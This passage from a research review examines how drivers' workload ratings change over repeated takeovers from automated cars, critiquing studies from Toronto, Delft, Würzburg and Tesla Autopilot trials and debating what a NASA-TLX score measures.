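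A made-up example shows how such differences can look like accumulation. Suppose the 72 drives with one takeover have an average score of 40, and the 37 drives with more than one have an average of 50. An analyst lists every takeover with the score of its drive. First takeovers come from all 109 drives and average 43.4, while second takeovers come only from the 37 drives with more than one and average 50. The score seems to rise by 6.6 points from the first takeover to the second, although nobody's load changed during a drive. Listing each drive once, with its number of takeovers, would still compare the same two sets of drives.

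Drives with several takeovers could have scored higher for many reasons. The load may have led to the takeovers, if drivers took over more often because they found the scenario hard. The regression adjusts for some conditions, such as heavy traffic at night, but not for whatever else made a particular drive difficult. An uneasy driver might both switch often between manual and automated driving and give high ratings. A driver also has to hand control back to the automation before taking over again, so each extra takeover adds a handover and two decisions.

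People who switch repeatedly between manual and automated driving may also be unusual. In the same laboratory's earlier study, trips with more than one change of control made up less than 20% of the observations, and Ansar and colleagues excluded them from the analysis of how much of a trip people spent in automated mode.

If load adds up over repeated takeovers, it would be a change within one driver. *Taking Back the Wheel*, Bo Zhang's thesis on takeovers in cars and in platoons of automated trucks, considers both differences between drivers and variation within a driver. The Toronto regression has no term for the driver, so it cannot separate the two. Azimi and colleagues modeled their NASA-TLX ratings with a separate baseline for each driver, called a random intercept, which allows for some people rating everything high.

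For the Toronto data, the analysts would need a baseline and would also have to separate each driver's usual number of takeovers from how much a particular drive differs from it. If a driver who normally takes over once gives a higher workload score to a drive with three takeovers, the driver's general unease cannot explain the increase, but a hard scenario still could.

The missing driver term also makes the result look more certain than it is. If each driver took over about equally often in all their drives, the correction for repeated ratings that applies to shuttle experience would also lower this t-value, from 2.79 to about 2.0, which is borderline significant. The correction would be smaller if a driver's number of takeovers varied a lot between drives.

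### Steadier driving, perhaps

Ansar and Farooq also looked for learning in how the car moved during the four seconds after each discretionary takeover. The averages were:

| Measure | First (109) | Second (37) | Third or later (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal instability | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Lateral instability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of acceleration | 1.22 m/s² | 1.19 m/s² | 1.14 m/s² |
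| Average acceleration | −0.50 m/s² | −0.75 m/s² | −0.65 m/s² |
| Average speed | 23.66 m/s | 23.46 m/s | 23.72 m/s |

They interpret the fall in longitudinal instability as a learning effect. The drop from the first takeover to the second is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone if the takeovers are independent. They also attribute the lower speed after the second takeover to caution and the later increase to growing confidence, but differences of 0.2 or 0.3 m/s could easily be due to chance.

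The evidence for learning is weaker than the instability index suggests. The index fell by 19% from the first takeover to the second, but the standard deviation of acceleration, which measures nearly the same thing over the same four seconds, fell by only about 2%. Average deceleration was somewhat higher after the second takeover, so drivers may have braked in shorter bursts rather than more gently. Only some drivers took over a second time, and they may have been smoother drivers from the start. Comparing the first and second takeovers within the same 37 drives would settle that.

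Better driving would be compatible with rising load, because a driver who tries harder can drive more smoothly and also report more effort. Separate ratings of effort and frustration would help distinguish drivers who are trying harder from those who are getting fed up, but Ansar and Farooq report only a single score.

### Sixty-four takeovers by one driver

Marfoglia (2020), in *The influence of take-over requests on driver workload*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, set out to compare the workload of more than 100 people with different personalities. The COVID-19 pandemic made that impossible. Marfoglia instead became the only participant in an experiment meant to test the design, and drove 64 scenarios on a simulated motorway with one takeover in each. They covered every combination of:

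- a time budget of 0, 5, 10 or 15 seconds
- 0, 5, 10 or 15 vehicles per kilometre in each lane
- a request on a straight road or in a curve
- monitoring the road or playing Tetris beforehand

After each run, Marfoglia filled in the raw TLX on a tablet. A sensor on one finger recorded heart rate and heart-rate variability, with a chest strap as a backup. The schedule allowed 20 minutes per run, about 16 runs a day, and regular breaks.

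The load from the takeover request decreased during the experiment, which Marfoglia attributes to participants getting better at anticipating the request. The heart measures also indicated a decline in load over the runs. Lower heart activity can mean that the task has become easier, but Marfoglia notes that people also become relaxed, disengaged or demotivated when they do the same task for a long time.

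Easier scenarios towards the end do not seem to explain the decline. Marfoglia randomised their order, and takeovers in curves, which produced more workload on all the measures, made up 13 of the first 32 scheduled runs and 19 of the last 32. Tetris was spread less evenly and featured in 11 of the last 12 runs, so it may have affected the heart data near the end.

Marfoglia also suspects that filling in the questionnaire so many times led to respondent fatigue and response bias. Someone who has rated 50 nearly identical drives may repeat the previous marks without much thought, or mark what seems to be the right answer for the scenario. The ratings still fell as the time budget got longer, so the answers had probably not become entirely mechanical. But Marfoglia knew the time budgets were meant to matter, so biased answers could have produced the same pattern.

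The experiment's schedule fixed the number of takeovers, so a hard scenario could not lead to more of them. Because it had only one participant, differences between people could not create a false trend. The experiment provides at least one case in which takeovers did not become more demanding with repetition.

The experiment cannot show how common this is, and Marfoglia was an unusual driver. Having designed the simulation, Marfoglia knew that every request would come at one of two places on the road, and had driven past both many times. Someone who gets a takeover request once a week, on different roads, would have much less chance to learn when to expect one.

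The design also left little chance for load to build up. Marfoglia limited each run to one takeover to reduce the effects of time on task, and spent several minutes between runs exporting data and setting up the next one. If a takeover leaves a driver strained for five minutes, the strain would have faded before the next request. The Toronto drivers, by contrast, sometimes took over three or more times in a drive of about five minutes. Load could rise over takeovers that close together even if it falls over two weeks of practice.

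### Six days with an automated car

Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, studied repetition on a scale closer to ordinary use. Thirty-one people drove a simulated Level 3 car on six days, for about eight hours in total, at a research institute near Würzburg, Germany. They could bring anything to read, watch or eat, and switch the automation on and off as they wished. The car gave them 15 seconds to take over when it reached a limit, such as roadworks or missing lane markings.

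To study the effects of repetition, Metz and colleagues analysed the four half-hour drives and left out two longer, deliberately monotonous ones. The four drives contained 14 planned requests per driver, about one every nine minutes.

They did not use the NASA-TLX. After each drive, people stated how far they agreed with statements about it, including whether driving had been demanding, difficult or stressful. The tables in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* give averages that fit a scale from −1 to 3, with 1 as the neutral point. Moved to the more familiar range of 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), some of them are:

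| Statement | First session | Sixth session |
|---|---|---|
| Driving was demanding | 1.73 | 1.57 |
| Driving was difficult | 1.43 | 1.37 |
| Driving was stressful | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| I trust the system | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| Driving with the system would make me tired | 3.82 | 3.77 |
| During takeovers I felt safe | 4.17 | 4.21 |

People rated three statements about load, and only their ratings of stress changed significantly over the sessions (p = .035), with the lowest in the fourth. Ratings of demand and difficulty had little room to fall because people already disagreed with those statements after the first drive. Everyone had the same first drive, while the order of the other three varied, so the route may explain some of the early drop in stress.

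These statements also refer to the whole drive, which the automation mostly handled. People may have felt less stressed because they had come to trust the car, not because takeovers had become easier. They spent 68% of the automated driving time on other activities in the first session and about 80% in later ones, and they watched the road less.

Right after each takeover, drivers separately rated how critical the situation had been, from harmless to uncontrollable. They rated only 7 of 433 situations as dangerous. In the first session, ratings did not differ between takeovers made before and after the car's request. From the second session on, drivers rated takeovers made before the request as less critical, while their ratings of those made after it stayed the same (p = .027 for the difference in trend). Metz and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned to use the navigation system's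 announcements of exits and motorway intersections to take over early, without time pressure.

Those early takeovers are unusual in the research because the route required them but the driver started them. They come close to the condition the Toronto experiment lacked, a mandatory takeover without a request. The comparison is imperfect because drivers mostly took over early at exits and intersections, while they got no advance notice of roadworks or missing lane markings. Criticality ratings also measure perceived danger, and a safe takeover can still take effort. But if each takeover had made the next one harder, these ratings would probably have risen at least slightly, and they did not rise in either group of takeovers.

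Drivers' performance changed little across sessions. They looked at the road within a second of the request and took control after three to four seconds. They were slower in the second session, then recovered. Experts who scored videos of the takeovers found no significant change. Metz and colleagues think there may have been too few requests for drivers to adapt, or that the situation largely determines what a driver has to do after a request.

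On average, people were about 0.6 points sleepier after a drive than before it on a standard sleepiness scale, even though they became less stressed from the first day to the fourth. In a simulator study of repeated use, Wörle and Metz (2023) found that about half the drivers slept while the car was driving. A sleeping driver has almost no workload but would probably find the next takeover very demanding. A low workload rating for the automated part of a drive therefore doesn't guarantee an easy takeover.

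The six-day experiment was part of L3Pilot, a European project on automated driving. The project's report on repeated use, *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, covers a simulator study, a study in a car that a hidden human drove, and a trial on real roads. Overall, people got used to the automation over several drives, gained trust in it and judged it positively. This finding concerns trust and acceptance, not workload, and someone who trusts a car completely can still be annoyed when it repeatedly interrupts a film.

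### Separating practice from strain

Several processes could change the ratings over a series of takeovers, and some of them pull in opposite directions:

| Process | Likely effect on ratings | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Load falls, mostly over the first few takeovers | The improvement is still there the next day |
| Accumulation | Load rises with each recent takeover | The rise is steeper when takeovers are close together, and a short rest removes it |
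| Fatigue | Load rises with time spent in the car | It also appears after an equally long drive without takeovers |
| Annoyance at interruption | Frustration rises more than mental demand | It is stronger when the takeover interrupts a book or a film than when the driver is monitoring |
| Questionnaire fatigue | Ratings become more alike, whatever the task | It depends on the number of forms, not the number of takeovers |

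Ratings that stay flat over repeated takeovers could therefore mean that load hasn't changed, or that learning has reduced it as much as repetition has added to it. The overall score makes a build-up harder to detect, since a fall in mental demand can offset a rise in frustration. The time pressure that the Southampton drivers reported after reading may partly have been annoyance at the frequent interruptions, but they gave only one rating per drive, so it is impossible to tell whether it grew during the drive.

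Some existing experiments could already give a rough answer. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft, each driver did a practice drive and then took over nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities and three memory tasks. The order followed a Latin square, so each combination came equally often in each position. Researchers use this design to stop practice and fatigue from favouring any one condition, but if drivers rate their load after every takeover, researchers can also average the ratings at each position to see how load changes from the first takeover to the ninth. The Wuhan team could try something similar with its 16 ratings per driver.

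Separating the processes would take an experiment in which everyone rates the same final takeover. Drivers would first practise until their ratings stopped falling, so that learning was largely over. Each would then do two 40-minute drives on different days, in random order, both ending with the same takeover request and hazard. One drive would include eight earlier takeovers, while the other would have none but would start with a single stretch of manual driving, so that the total amount of manual driving was equal. Drivers would rate only the last takeover, using all six subscales.

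Because both drives last equally long, general fatigue should affect them about equally, and a higher rating after eight takeovers would suggest accumulation or annoyance. To tell accumulation from annoyance, half the drivers could read during the automated stretches while the other half monitored the road. Annoyance should raise frustration mainly among the drivers who read, whereas accumulated strain should affect both groups. A further takeover after a 15-minute rest would show whether the load had faded. Some drivers could also fill in the form after every takeover and others only after the last. If these two groups rated the last takeover differently, filling in the form repeatedly would be a likely reason.

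The experiment would need about 125 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference, assuming that ratings vary as much as they did in Toronto (a standard deviation of about 24 points) and that two ratings by the same driver have a correlation of 0.5. That is about four times as many drivers as Metz and colleagues tested, and comparing readers with monitors would require even more.

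Discretionary takeovers are harder to study in this way, because a takeover is no longer discretionary once the experimenter decides how many there will be. Experimenters could instead vary how often drivers have a reason to take over. For instance, the automation could get stuck behind a slow lorry twice in one drive and eight times in another, with drivers free to ignore the lorries. The analysis would compare drives by the randomly assigned number of lorries rather than the number of takeovers, which depends on the driver. Since being stuck behind a lorry is annoying in itself, a control group would need to meet the same lorries without being able to take over.

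## Reported load compared with other measures: Tesla drivers on Dutch motorways

If drivers' workload ratings fall over a series of takeovers, the task may have become less demanding, or it may only feel that way. An experiment with a Tesla in the Netherlands suggests that reported and measured load can diverge. Tesla owners reported much less load when the car drove itself than when they drove manually, but they were no quicker at a side task that measures spare attention. Drivers overall were slower at the side task when the car drove itself. *Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019), which reports the experiment, concludes that drivers underestimate how much attention it takes to supervise the car.

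These drivers were supervising a Level 2 system. Neither this experiment nor a British one with nine Tesla drivers was designed to study takeovers, so both provide only indirect evidence about takeover ratings.

### Two roads, with and without Autopilot

Eight of the 16 participants owned a Tesla, and seven of these owners used Autopilot every day. The other eight had never used driving automation, not even adaptive cruise control. Everyone drove a Tesla Model S on a busy stretch of the Amsterdam ring road and on a quiet, straight motorway between Almere and Lelystad, where they usually ended up behind a lorry. They drove each road once manually and once with Autopilot, in random order.

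Each of the four drives lasted about ten minutes. In the second half, drivers did a detection-response task, pressing a button strapped to one finger whenever they heard a tone, which came every 3 to 5 seconds. After each drive, they filled in the raw TLX. Some data were missing, so the averages come from slightly fewer people:

| Road and mode | TLX, owners (7) | TLX, newcomers (8) | Response time, owners (6) | Response time, newcomers (8) |
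|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, Autopilot | 24.3 | 42.9 | 548 ms | 532 ms |
| Busy, manual | 48.3 | 42.6 | 491 ms | 460 ms |
| Quiet, Autopilot | 10.2 | 24.7 | 379 ms | 451 ms |
| Quiet, manual | 32.0 | 29.6 | 386 ms | 420 ms |

With Autopilot, the owners' ratings were 23 points lower on average (p = .003), while the newcomers' were 2 points lower (p = .70). Across both groups, drivers responded to the tone 38 ms more slowly with Autopilot (p = .006), though they did not miss significantly more tones. The slowdown was about 64 ms on the busy road and 13 ms on the quiet one. The effect is modest, since manual driving typically slows responses by about 52 ms compared with not driving.

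Both the ratings and the response times were clearly higher on the busy road, so the two measures gave different results only for the effect of automation.

### The owners did not clearly slow down

The case for underestimated load is strongest if the same people reported less load and responded more slowly. But the owners, whose ratings fell, slowed by only 25 ms on average, compared with about 52 ms for the newcomers. The 95% confidence interval for the owners, calculated from the published test statistics, is roughly −12 to 62 ms, so they may not have slowed at all. On the quiet road they were 7 ms faster with Autopilot. But the difference between the groups was not significant (p = .28), so the owners may also have slowed as much as the newcomers.

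The Tesla owners' response times to the tone do not match the drop in workload they reported with Autopilot. When they drove manually, their workload ratings were 16 points lower on the quiet road than on the busy one, and their responses were 105 ms faster. On the busy road, their ratings were 24 points lower with Autopilot than with manual driving, but their responses were 57 ms slower. If Autopilot had freed as much attention as the quiet road did, they should have responded faster.

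### Underestimated load, or two different quantities?

Stapel and colleagues explain the mismatch by the kinds of work that automation removes and adds. A practised driver keeps the car in its lane almost without thinking, so automating that task saves little attention. Monitoring the automation for mistakes is a new task that does need attention, and drivers may not notice how much they are using. This would be a safety problem if owners concluded that they had attention to spare for a phone.

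The best evidence for this explanation is that the owners rated mental demand lower with Autopilot, along with the other five subscales. If only physical demand had fallen, the questionnaire and the side task would have been measuring different kinds of load. Stapel and colleagues also cite a road experiment with a Volvo by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, in which drivers rated their mental effort lower with automation than without it (67% against 79%) but made more errors on a visual side task.

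Boredom can also slow responses, so a slow response to the tone might indicate too little load instead of too much, as Vasta and Biondi (2025) warn in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Boredom is an unlikely explanation for the Dutch result, because drivers did not report being sleepier with Autopilot, their responses did not get slower as the drive went on, and the slowdown was largest in busy traffic.

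A better explanation is that the side task measured the drivers' priorities. The experimenters told drivers to keep their attention on the road and repeatedly reminded them to watch for situations that Autopilot might mishandle, and a safety instructor sat beside them. Drivers who took this seriously might answer a tone slightly later without finding the supervision hard. Their ratings could then be accurate, because the NASA-TLX measures experienced load rather than attention. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) similarly suggests that slower responses in an American study of Level 2 cars may reflect drivers paying more attention to their surroundings when the automation is on.

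The owners' ratings may also partly reflect how much they like their cars. Stapel and colleagues recruited them through a Tesla forum and acknowledge that general satisfaction may have influenced the workload scores. The ratings dropped on all six subscales, as one would expect from people who approve of Autopilot as a whole. One of the owners was the experiment's safety instructor, who had already watched eight other participants.

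The data don't show which explanation is right. Eye tracking would have shown whether drivers watched the road more closely with Autopilot, but the software kept crashing and produced full recordings for only two people. An experimenter could vary the instructions, telling drivers on some trips to give the tone priority. If the slowdown disappeared, the drivers' priorities would be the likely cause. If it remained while the ratings stayed low, drivers would probably be underestimating the load.

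### The disagreement is small in other studies

Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies that compared manual driving with Level 2 automation. Behavioural measures, nearly all of them response times in detection-response tasks, indicated slightly more load with automation (about 0.13 standard deviations, p = .019). Self-reported load was lower with automation, but not significantly (about 0.23 standard deviations, p = .09). Physiological measures showed no difference.

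The disagreement in the Dutch experiment is therefore in the usual direction but unusually large. Only two of the eight studies with behavioural measures found a significant main effect, and the Dutch experiment was one of them. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias, which tends to inflate pooled effects. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021) tested 71 drivers on real roads, more than four times as many as Stapel and colleagues. They found no difference between manual and Level 2 driving in response time, heart rate or heart-rate variability.

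Self-reported workload also depended on whether drivers had a non-driving task. When they had one in both modes, they rated automated driving 0.58 standard deviations less demanding than manual driving. Without one, the difference was only 0.06.

### Heart rate and breathing in nine test drivers

Stapel and colleagues also recorded heart activity, but neither automation nor traffic had a detectable effect on it. Talking and gripping the wheel disturbed the signal. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019) obtained cleaner recordings in *Acclimatizing to automation*, a study of nine car company employees who had used driver assistance before but never a Tesla. Each followed a lead car along British motorways with Autopilot on, for about 32 minutes in each direction. On one of the two drives, they also pressed a button at every bridge, which made almost no difference to their workload ratings.

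The averages were:

| Measure | First drive | Second drive |
|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX (0–100) | 21 | 16 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 71.1 | 66.4 |
| Heart-rate variability | 48.5 ms | 52.8 ms |
| Breathing rate (breaths per minute) | 17.0 | 16.5 |

Heikoop and colleagues interpreted the lower ratings and heart rate as a sign that drivers were getting used to the car. They considered the sample too small for significance tests but published every driver's scores. A paired comparison of those scores gives p-values of about .04 for the ratings and .006 for heart rate.

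Heart rate and reported workload both fell on average, but the two changes did not match closely in individual drivers. One driver's heart rate dropped from 82 to 73 beats per minute while the workload rating stayed at 14. Another's rating fell from 31 to 20 while heart rate dropped by less than 3 beats per minute. Across the nine drivers, the correlation between the two changes is only about 0.2, and the small sample makes this estimate imprecise. Heart rate also falls over time in manual driving, so part of the drop may come from sitting still. The experiment had no manual drive for comparison, so it cannot show whether the automation lowered load.

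The drivers took control from Autopilot 13 times, nine of them on the first drive, most often because another car had merged in front. These takeovers may have raised the workload ratings. Two drivers took over twice on the first drive and never on the second, and their ratings fell by 11 and 15 points, two of the three largest drops. But the traffic that made them intervene could also have made the first drive harder in other ways.

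Heikoop and colleagues probably swapped two of the subscale scores. They list average ratings of 26 for physical demand and 8 for mental demand, but describe physical demand as particularly low.

### What carries over to takeovers

A supervised drive is most like the part of a takeover experiment in which drivers monitor the road before a request. If drivers underestimate the load of monitoring, they may have less attention left for the takeover than we would expect from their ratings. In Level 3 driving, drivers may be reading or watching a film before a request instead, and the Dutch result provides little evidence about the load of those activities.

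Experience may also affect how drivers rate takeovers. Nearly everyone in a takeover experiment is new to Level 3 automation, and in that respect resembles the eight Dutch newcomers, whose ratings hardly changed with Autopilot. If owners of Level 3 cars come to rate the automated drive as easy, takeovers could seem harder by contrast. Or familiarity could lower their ratings of takeovers too, whether or not the takeovers demand less attention.

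A takeover would be difficult to measure with a detection-response task because the tones come 3 to 5 seconds apart. A three-second takeover would contain one tone at most, so researchers would need to average over many takeovers. The tones may also add to the load. In the Dutch experiment, drivers' spoken ratings of mental demand rose from 32 to 37 on a 0–100 scale after five minutes with the tones. Stapel and colleagues report a p-value of .027 for this rise, but their test statistic corresponds to about .10.

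### Does reported load predict the takeover?

Load ratings that predicted how well a takeover will go would be useful even if drivers misjudged their load. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers who reported more load took slightly longer to take over. In their simulator, 42 drivers each received 21 takeover requests, for a motorway exit, an accident or fog, with a time budget of 10 seconds. Before each request, drivers either had no task or worked on a memory, counting or navigation task. The analysis covers 812 takeovers.

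After every takeover, drivers filled in the NASA-TLX and a trust questionnaire. Each time, the researchers reminded them to rate only the period before the takeover. Several other takeover experiments would have been easier to interpret with this instruction.

Wang and colleagues analysed the results with a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once and can combine related measures into one underlying variable. Their workload variable combines mental demand, temporal demand, effort and frustration. They dropped physical demand and performance because those two subscales were only weakly related to the rest. Takeover quality combines braking, acceleration and the largest deviation from the lane centre. The model gives these standardized coefficients:

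| Relationship | Coefficient | Variation explained, taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| More workload, longer takeover time | 0.202 | 4% |
| More trust, longer takeover time | 0.137 | 2% |
| More trust, better takeover quality | 0.083 | 0.7% |

A coefficient of 0.202 means that a rating one standard deviation higher goes with a takeover time 0.202 standard deviations longer. If takeover times had a standard deviation of one second, the difference would be a fifth of a second, which hardly matters with a 10-second time budget. Neither workload nor takeover time was significantly related to takeover quality.

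The paper has some inconsistencies. One row of its results labels 0.225 as the link between trust and quality, but the figure is evidently for workload and takeover time. In the discussion, Wang and colleagues write that trust was not related to takeover time, and later that it was. They also call all their measures of model fit acceptable, although the comparative fit index is 0.931, below their own minimum of 0.95.

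A larger concern is that the assigned tasks could have produced the link between workload and takeover time. Someone counting backwards from 3,000 in threes may finish a number before reacting to the takeover request, and will also rate the period as demanding. The published model does not include the task as a separate predictor, so it does not show whether the workload rating improves the prediction of takeover time once the task is known.

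Drivers answered the questionnaires after the takeover, which also weakens the case for prediction. Despite the reminders, a driver who had just reacted late might have remembered the earlier task as harder, and a smooth takeover might have raised trust in the car. In Toronto, where drivers also gave their ratings afterwards, the TLX score contributed less than any other variable to a model of response times.

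Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found a stronger role for a related measure, spare capacity, but in relation to takeover quality. They analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers at Delft. They defined spare capacity as how capable drivers feel minus how demanding they find the situation, and measured it with eye movements and questions partly adapted from the NASA-TLX. Drivers with more spare capacity generally drove better after taking over and were more satisfied with their performance.

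However, those drivers answered the questions after the takeover. They rated how well they could react, change lanes and stay safe, so someone who had narrowly avoided a crash would naturally report being less capable. Such a score can help explain a takeover, but a car could not use it to decide beforehand whether a driver is ready.

To test whether the ratings predict takeover performance, experimenters would need to collect them just before the takeover request. They could pause the simulator at random moments, ask for the six ratings, and resume the drive with a takeover request on only some trials, so that drivers did not learn to treat the questionnaire as a warning. The ratings would be useful if they predicted takeover time and quality among drivers doing the same task.

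## The dispute over what a NASA-TLX score measures

Many takeover studies combine the six NASA-TLX subscales into one score. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) concludes that this score has no mathematical meaning and advises researchers to analyse the subscales separately. Others defend workload ratings as tools for prediction, whatever they measure. For takeovers, the safest use of the questionnaire is to compare one subscale at a time between conditions that the same drivers rated.

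### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Takeover time is on a ratio scale because it has a true zero, so a takeover of 4 seconds takes twice as long as one of 2 seconds. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, has an arbitrary zero, but equal differences mean the same amount anywhere on the scale. If temporal demand is on an interval scale, going from 40 to 60 adds as much time pressure as going from 60 to 80, but a rating of 80 does not mean twice as much time pressure as 40. If it is on an ordinal scale, only the order of the ratings is meaningful. A driver who rates three takeovers 40, 60 and 80 has ranked them by time pressure, but the second may have felt almost as rushed as the third.

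The level of measurement determines which calculations make sense. Ranks and medians need only an ordinal scale, while averages and ordinary regressions need an interval scale.

Bolton and colleagues used an existing method to find the level of measurement of each subscale and of the overall score. They found that researchers can usually treat the subscales as interval scales when analysing groups, but only as ordinal scales when analysing one person's ratings. An experimenter can therefore compare drivers' average temporal demand after mandatory and discretionary takeovers. But if one driver's rating rises from 20 to 60 and another's from 40 to 60, the experimenter cannot conclude that the first driver's time pressure rose twice as much.

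In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) are more cautious, even about groups. Their review of workload measurement in human-computer interaction (HCI) cites evidence from Estes that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises. Near either end of the scale, workload must change more to move the rating by the same amount. A driver whose rating rises from 85 to 95 in an emergency may therefore have experienced a bigger increase in workload than one whose rating rises from 45 to 55. Averages would understate such increases, so Babaei and colleagues analyse ranks instead.

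### Six scales without a common unit

Even if all six subscales are interval scales, adding them up is a problem. In measurement theory, a statement about numbers is meaningless if an arbitrary choice of units can make it true or false. Suppose that drivers' average ratings of two takeovers differ on only two subscales:

| Takeover | Temporal demand | Frustration | Sum | Sum if frustration counts double |
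|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 70 | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Discretionary | 50 | 45 | 95 | 140 |

The mandatory takeover is more demanding if 10 points of frustration represent as much load as 10 points of time pressure, but the discretionary takeover is more demanding if they represent as much as 20. The interval property does not determine which equivalence is correct, because it concerns distances within one subscale, not how points on one subscale compare with points on another.

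Bolton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the weighted and raw scores. The paired comparisons used for weighting record which of two subscales mattered more, but not by how much, so they don't establish how many points on one subscale equal a point on another. If an analyst divided each subscale by its standard deviation before adding them up, the total would no longer depend on the units of the form. But the weight of frustration, for example, would then depend on how much frustration ratings varied in that sample of drivers.

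This weakens the Toronto results, since Ansar and Farooq analyse only a single score. Their regressions show which factors were associated with a higher or lower total, but weighting the subscales differently could change the size of every coefficient and perhaps the sign of some. A total is safer to interpret when all the subscales move in the same direction. The Dutch Tesla owners rated all six lower with Autopilot, so their total would fall with any set of positive weights.

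Ansar and Farooq could run the same regressions on each subscale. They would have to correct for running six tests, for example by requiring a p-value below .05/6, or about .008. In the mixed group, they could also count how many drivers rated temporal demand higher for their mandatory takeovers than for their discretionary ones. A sign test on that count uses only the order of each driver's ratings, so it is valid even if the ratings are ordinal.

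Babaei and colleagues give the opposite advice. They consider the overall score essential for comparing workload, and criticize 20 of the 75 HCI papers they sampled for comparing subscales without calculating it. They reason that Hart and Staveland chose the subscales because they correlated with workload, so no subscale measures workload by itself. This is a fair reason for an experimenter who finds a difference in temporal demand to report more time pressure rather than more workload. But it does not make the total meaningful, and time pressure may be what a designer choosing a time budget needs to know about.

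### Does a score have to measure something real?

Joost de Winter argued in 2014 that workload ratings need not correspond to any real quantity in a person's head. He saw them as operational measures, which researchers should judge by how well they predict outcomes that matter. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) compares such measures to a quality-of-life questionnaire that combines health, work and social support. The total score might predict the risk of suicide even though its components are different things.

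If prediction is all that matters, an arbitrary total is acceptable as long as it predicts well. But De Winter doubted that researchers had chosen the NASA-TLX because it worked best. He attributed its dominance to the "Matthew effect", in which something attracts more users because it is already popular. NASA's name probably helped the questionnaire become popular in the first place. Babaei and colleagues found 270 papers measuring workload that were published from 2011 to 2020 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and all but two used the NASA-TLX.

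In *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014) agree with de Winter that workload is an operational concept and that many researchers choose the NASA-TLX out of habit, but they object to treating its score as a complete measure of workload. People often try harder to keep their performance steady and are not always aware of doing so, so the extra load may not show in their performance or their ratings. De Waard and Lewis-Evans recommend combining ratings with performance measures and, if possible, physiological ones. They do not expect these measures to agree, since a single measure would be enough if they did.

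They also argue that a rating scale used alone has no absolute reference point, so it supports comparisons only between ratings from the same people. By this standard, only the mixed group in Toronto can show which type of takeover is more demanding.

The overall score has predicted performance poorly. Matthews and colleagues list its correlations with ten performance measures from seven samples, most of which did tasks that demand sustained attention. Higher reported workload went with significantly worse performance on only four of the ten measures. The performance subscale correlated significantly with seven, so people often knew how well they had done even when the overall score did not reflect it.

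In the one driving experiment on the list, which had 173 participants, the overall score had a correlation of 0.00 with unsteady lane-keeping and 0.02 with the speed of response to hazards. That experiment studied fatigue, but Wang and colleagues later found only a weak link between load ratings and takeover time in a takeover experiment. Matthews and colleagues think the relationship between the score and performance may be stronger within individuals. A driver's load could rise and fall with the difficulty of the road even if drivers who give high ratings perform no worse than others.

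Endsley and Sasangohar defend workload measures in one sentence of *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), their reply to de Winter and Eisma's critique of the field. They argue that calling the NASA-TLX invalid ignores extensive research on how different measures capture different aspects of workload. But this research includes work by Matthews and Hancock, who, together with de Winter, had cited it as a reason to doubt that the measures share one underlying quantity. If different measures capture different aspects, that supports using several of them, but it does not show that one questionnaire total captures workload as a whole. The reply also does not address the mathematical objection.

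Matthews and colleagues offer another interpretation, that people who rate their workload are judging themselves rather than reporting a quantity. An employee may regard moderate workload as doing the job properly and high workload as exploitation. Matthews and colleagues suggest asking people how far they see their load as imposed or chosen. The NASA-TLX has no such question, but one would be especially relevant to discretionary and mandatory takeovers. Two drivers might both rate effort at 70, one because the car forced a takeover and the other because they chose to drive a winding road for fun. Of the six subscales, only frustration is likely to distinguish them.

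### Workload or difficulty?

Other critics claim that the NASA-TLX measures how difficult people think a task is, not how much workload they experience. A 2018 experiment, one of several critical studies that Babaei and colleagues cite, tested this with a simple spatial memory task. The questionnaire failed the test of construct validity, meaning that its scores did not behave as a measure of perceived workload should. Participants also seemed to interpret the subscales differently from one another.

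How much it matters if a NASA-TLX score reflects perceived difficulty depends on the definition of workload. De Waard and Lewis-Evans define workload as the proportion of a person's capacity that a task uses, and equate it with difficulty for that person. By their definition, a good measure of perceived difficulty is a measure of workload. Difficulty and workload can differ more under Hart and Staveland's definition, which treats workload as the cost of reaching a certain level of performance. A driver might judge a takeover in heavy traffic to be difficult but make little effort and accept a clumsy lane change. If the rating reflects the difficulty of the situation, it will be too high as a measure of workload by this definition.

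Babaei and colleagues ran their own experiment, in which NASA-TLX scores did not rise with the difficulty of the task. They had 98 people type sentences online with a single key, choosing letters as groups of them lit up in turn. Each group of letters stayed lit for 1 second for some participants and half a second for the others. People with the faster display needed about twice as many steps per letter (11.8 against 5.6), yet their average raw TLX score was slightly lower (48 against 52), though not significantly so (p = .19).

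However, the two versions may not have differed much in difficulty. The faster display needed twice as many steps, but each took half as long. Going by the published averages, both groups typed about two words per minute. Of the 188 people who started the experiment, 100 finished, and if those who struggled most with the fast display gave up, the remaining ratings for it would be too low. The experiment also compared two groups of people, which de Waard and Lewis-Evans advise against.

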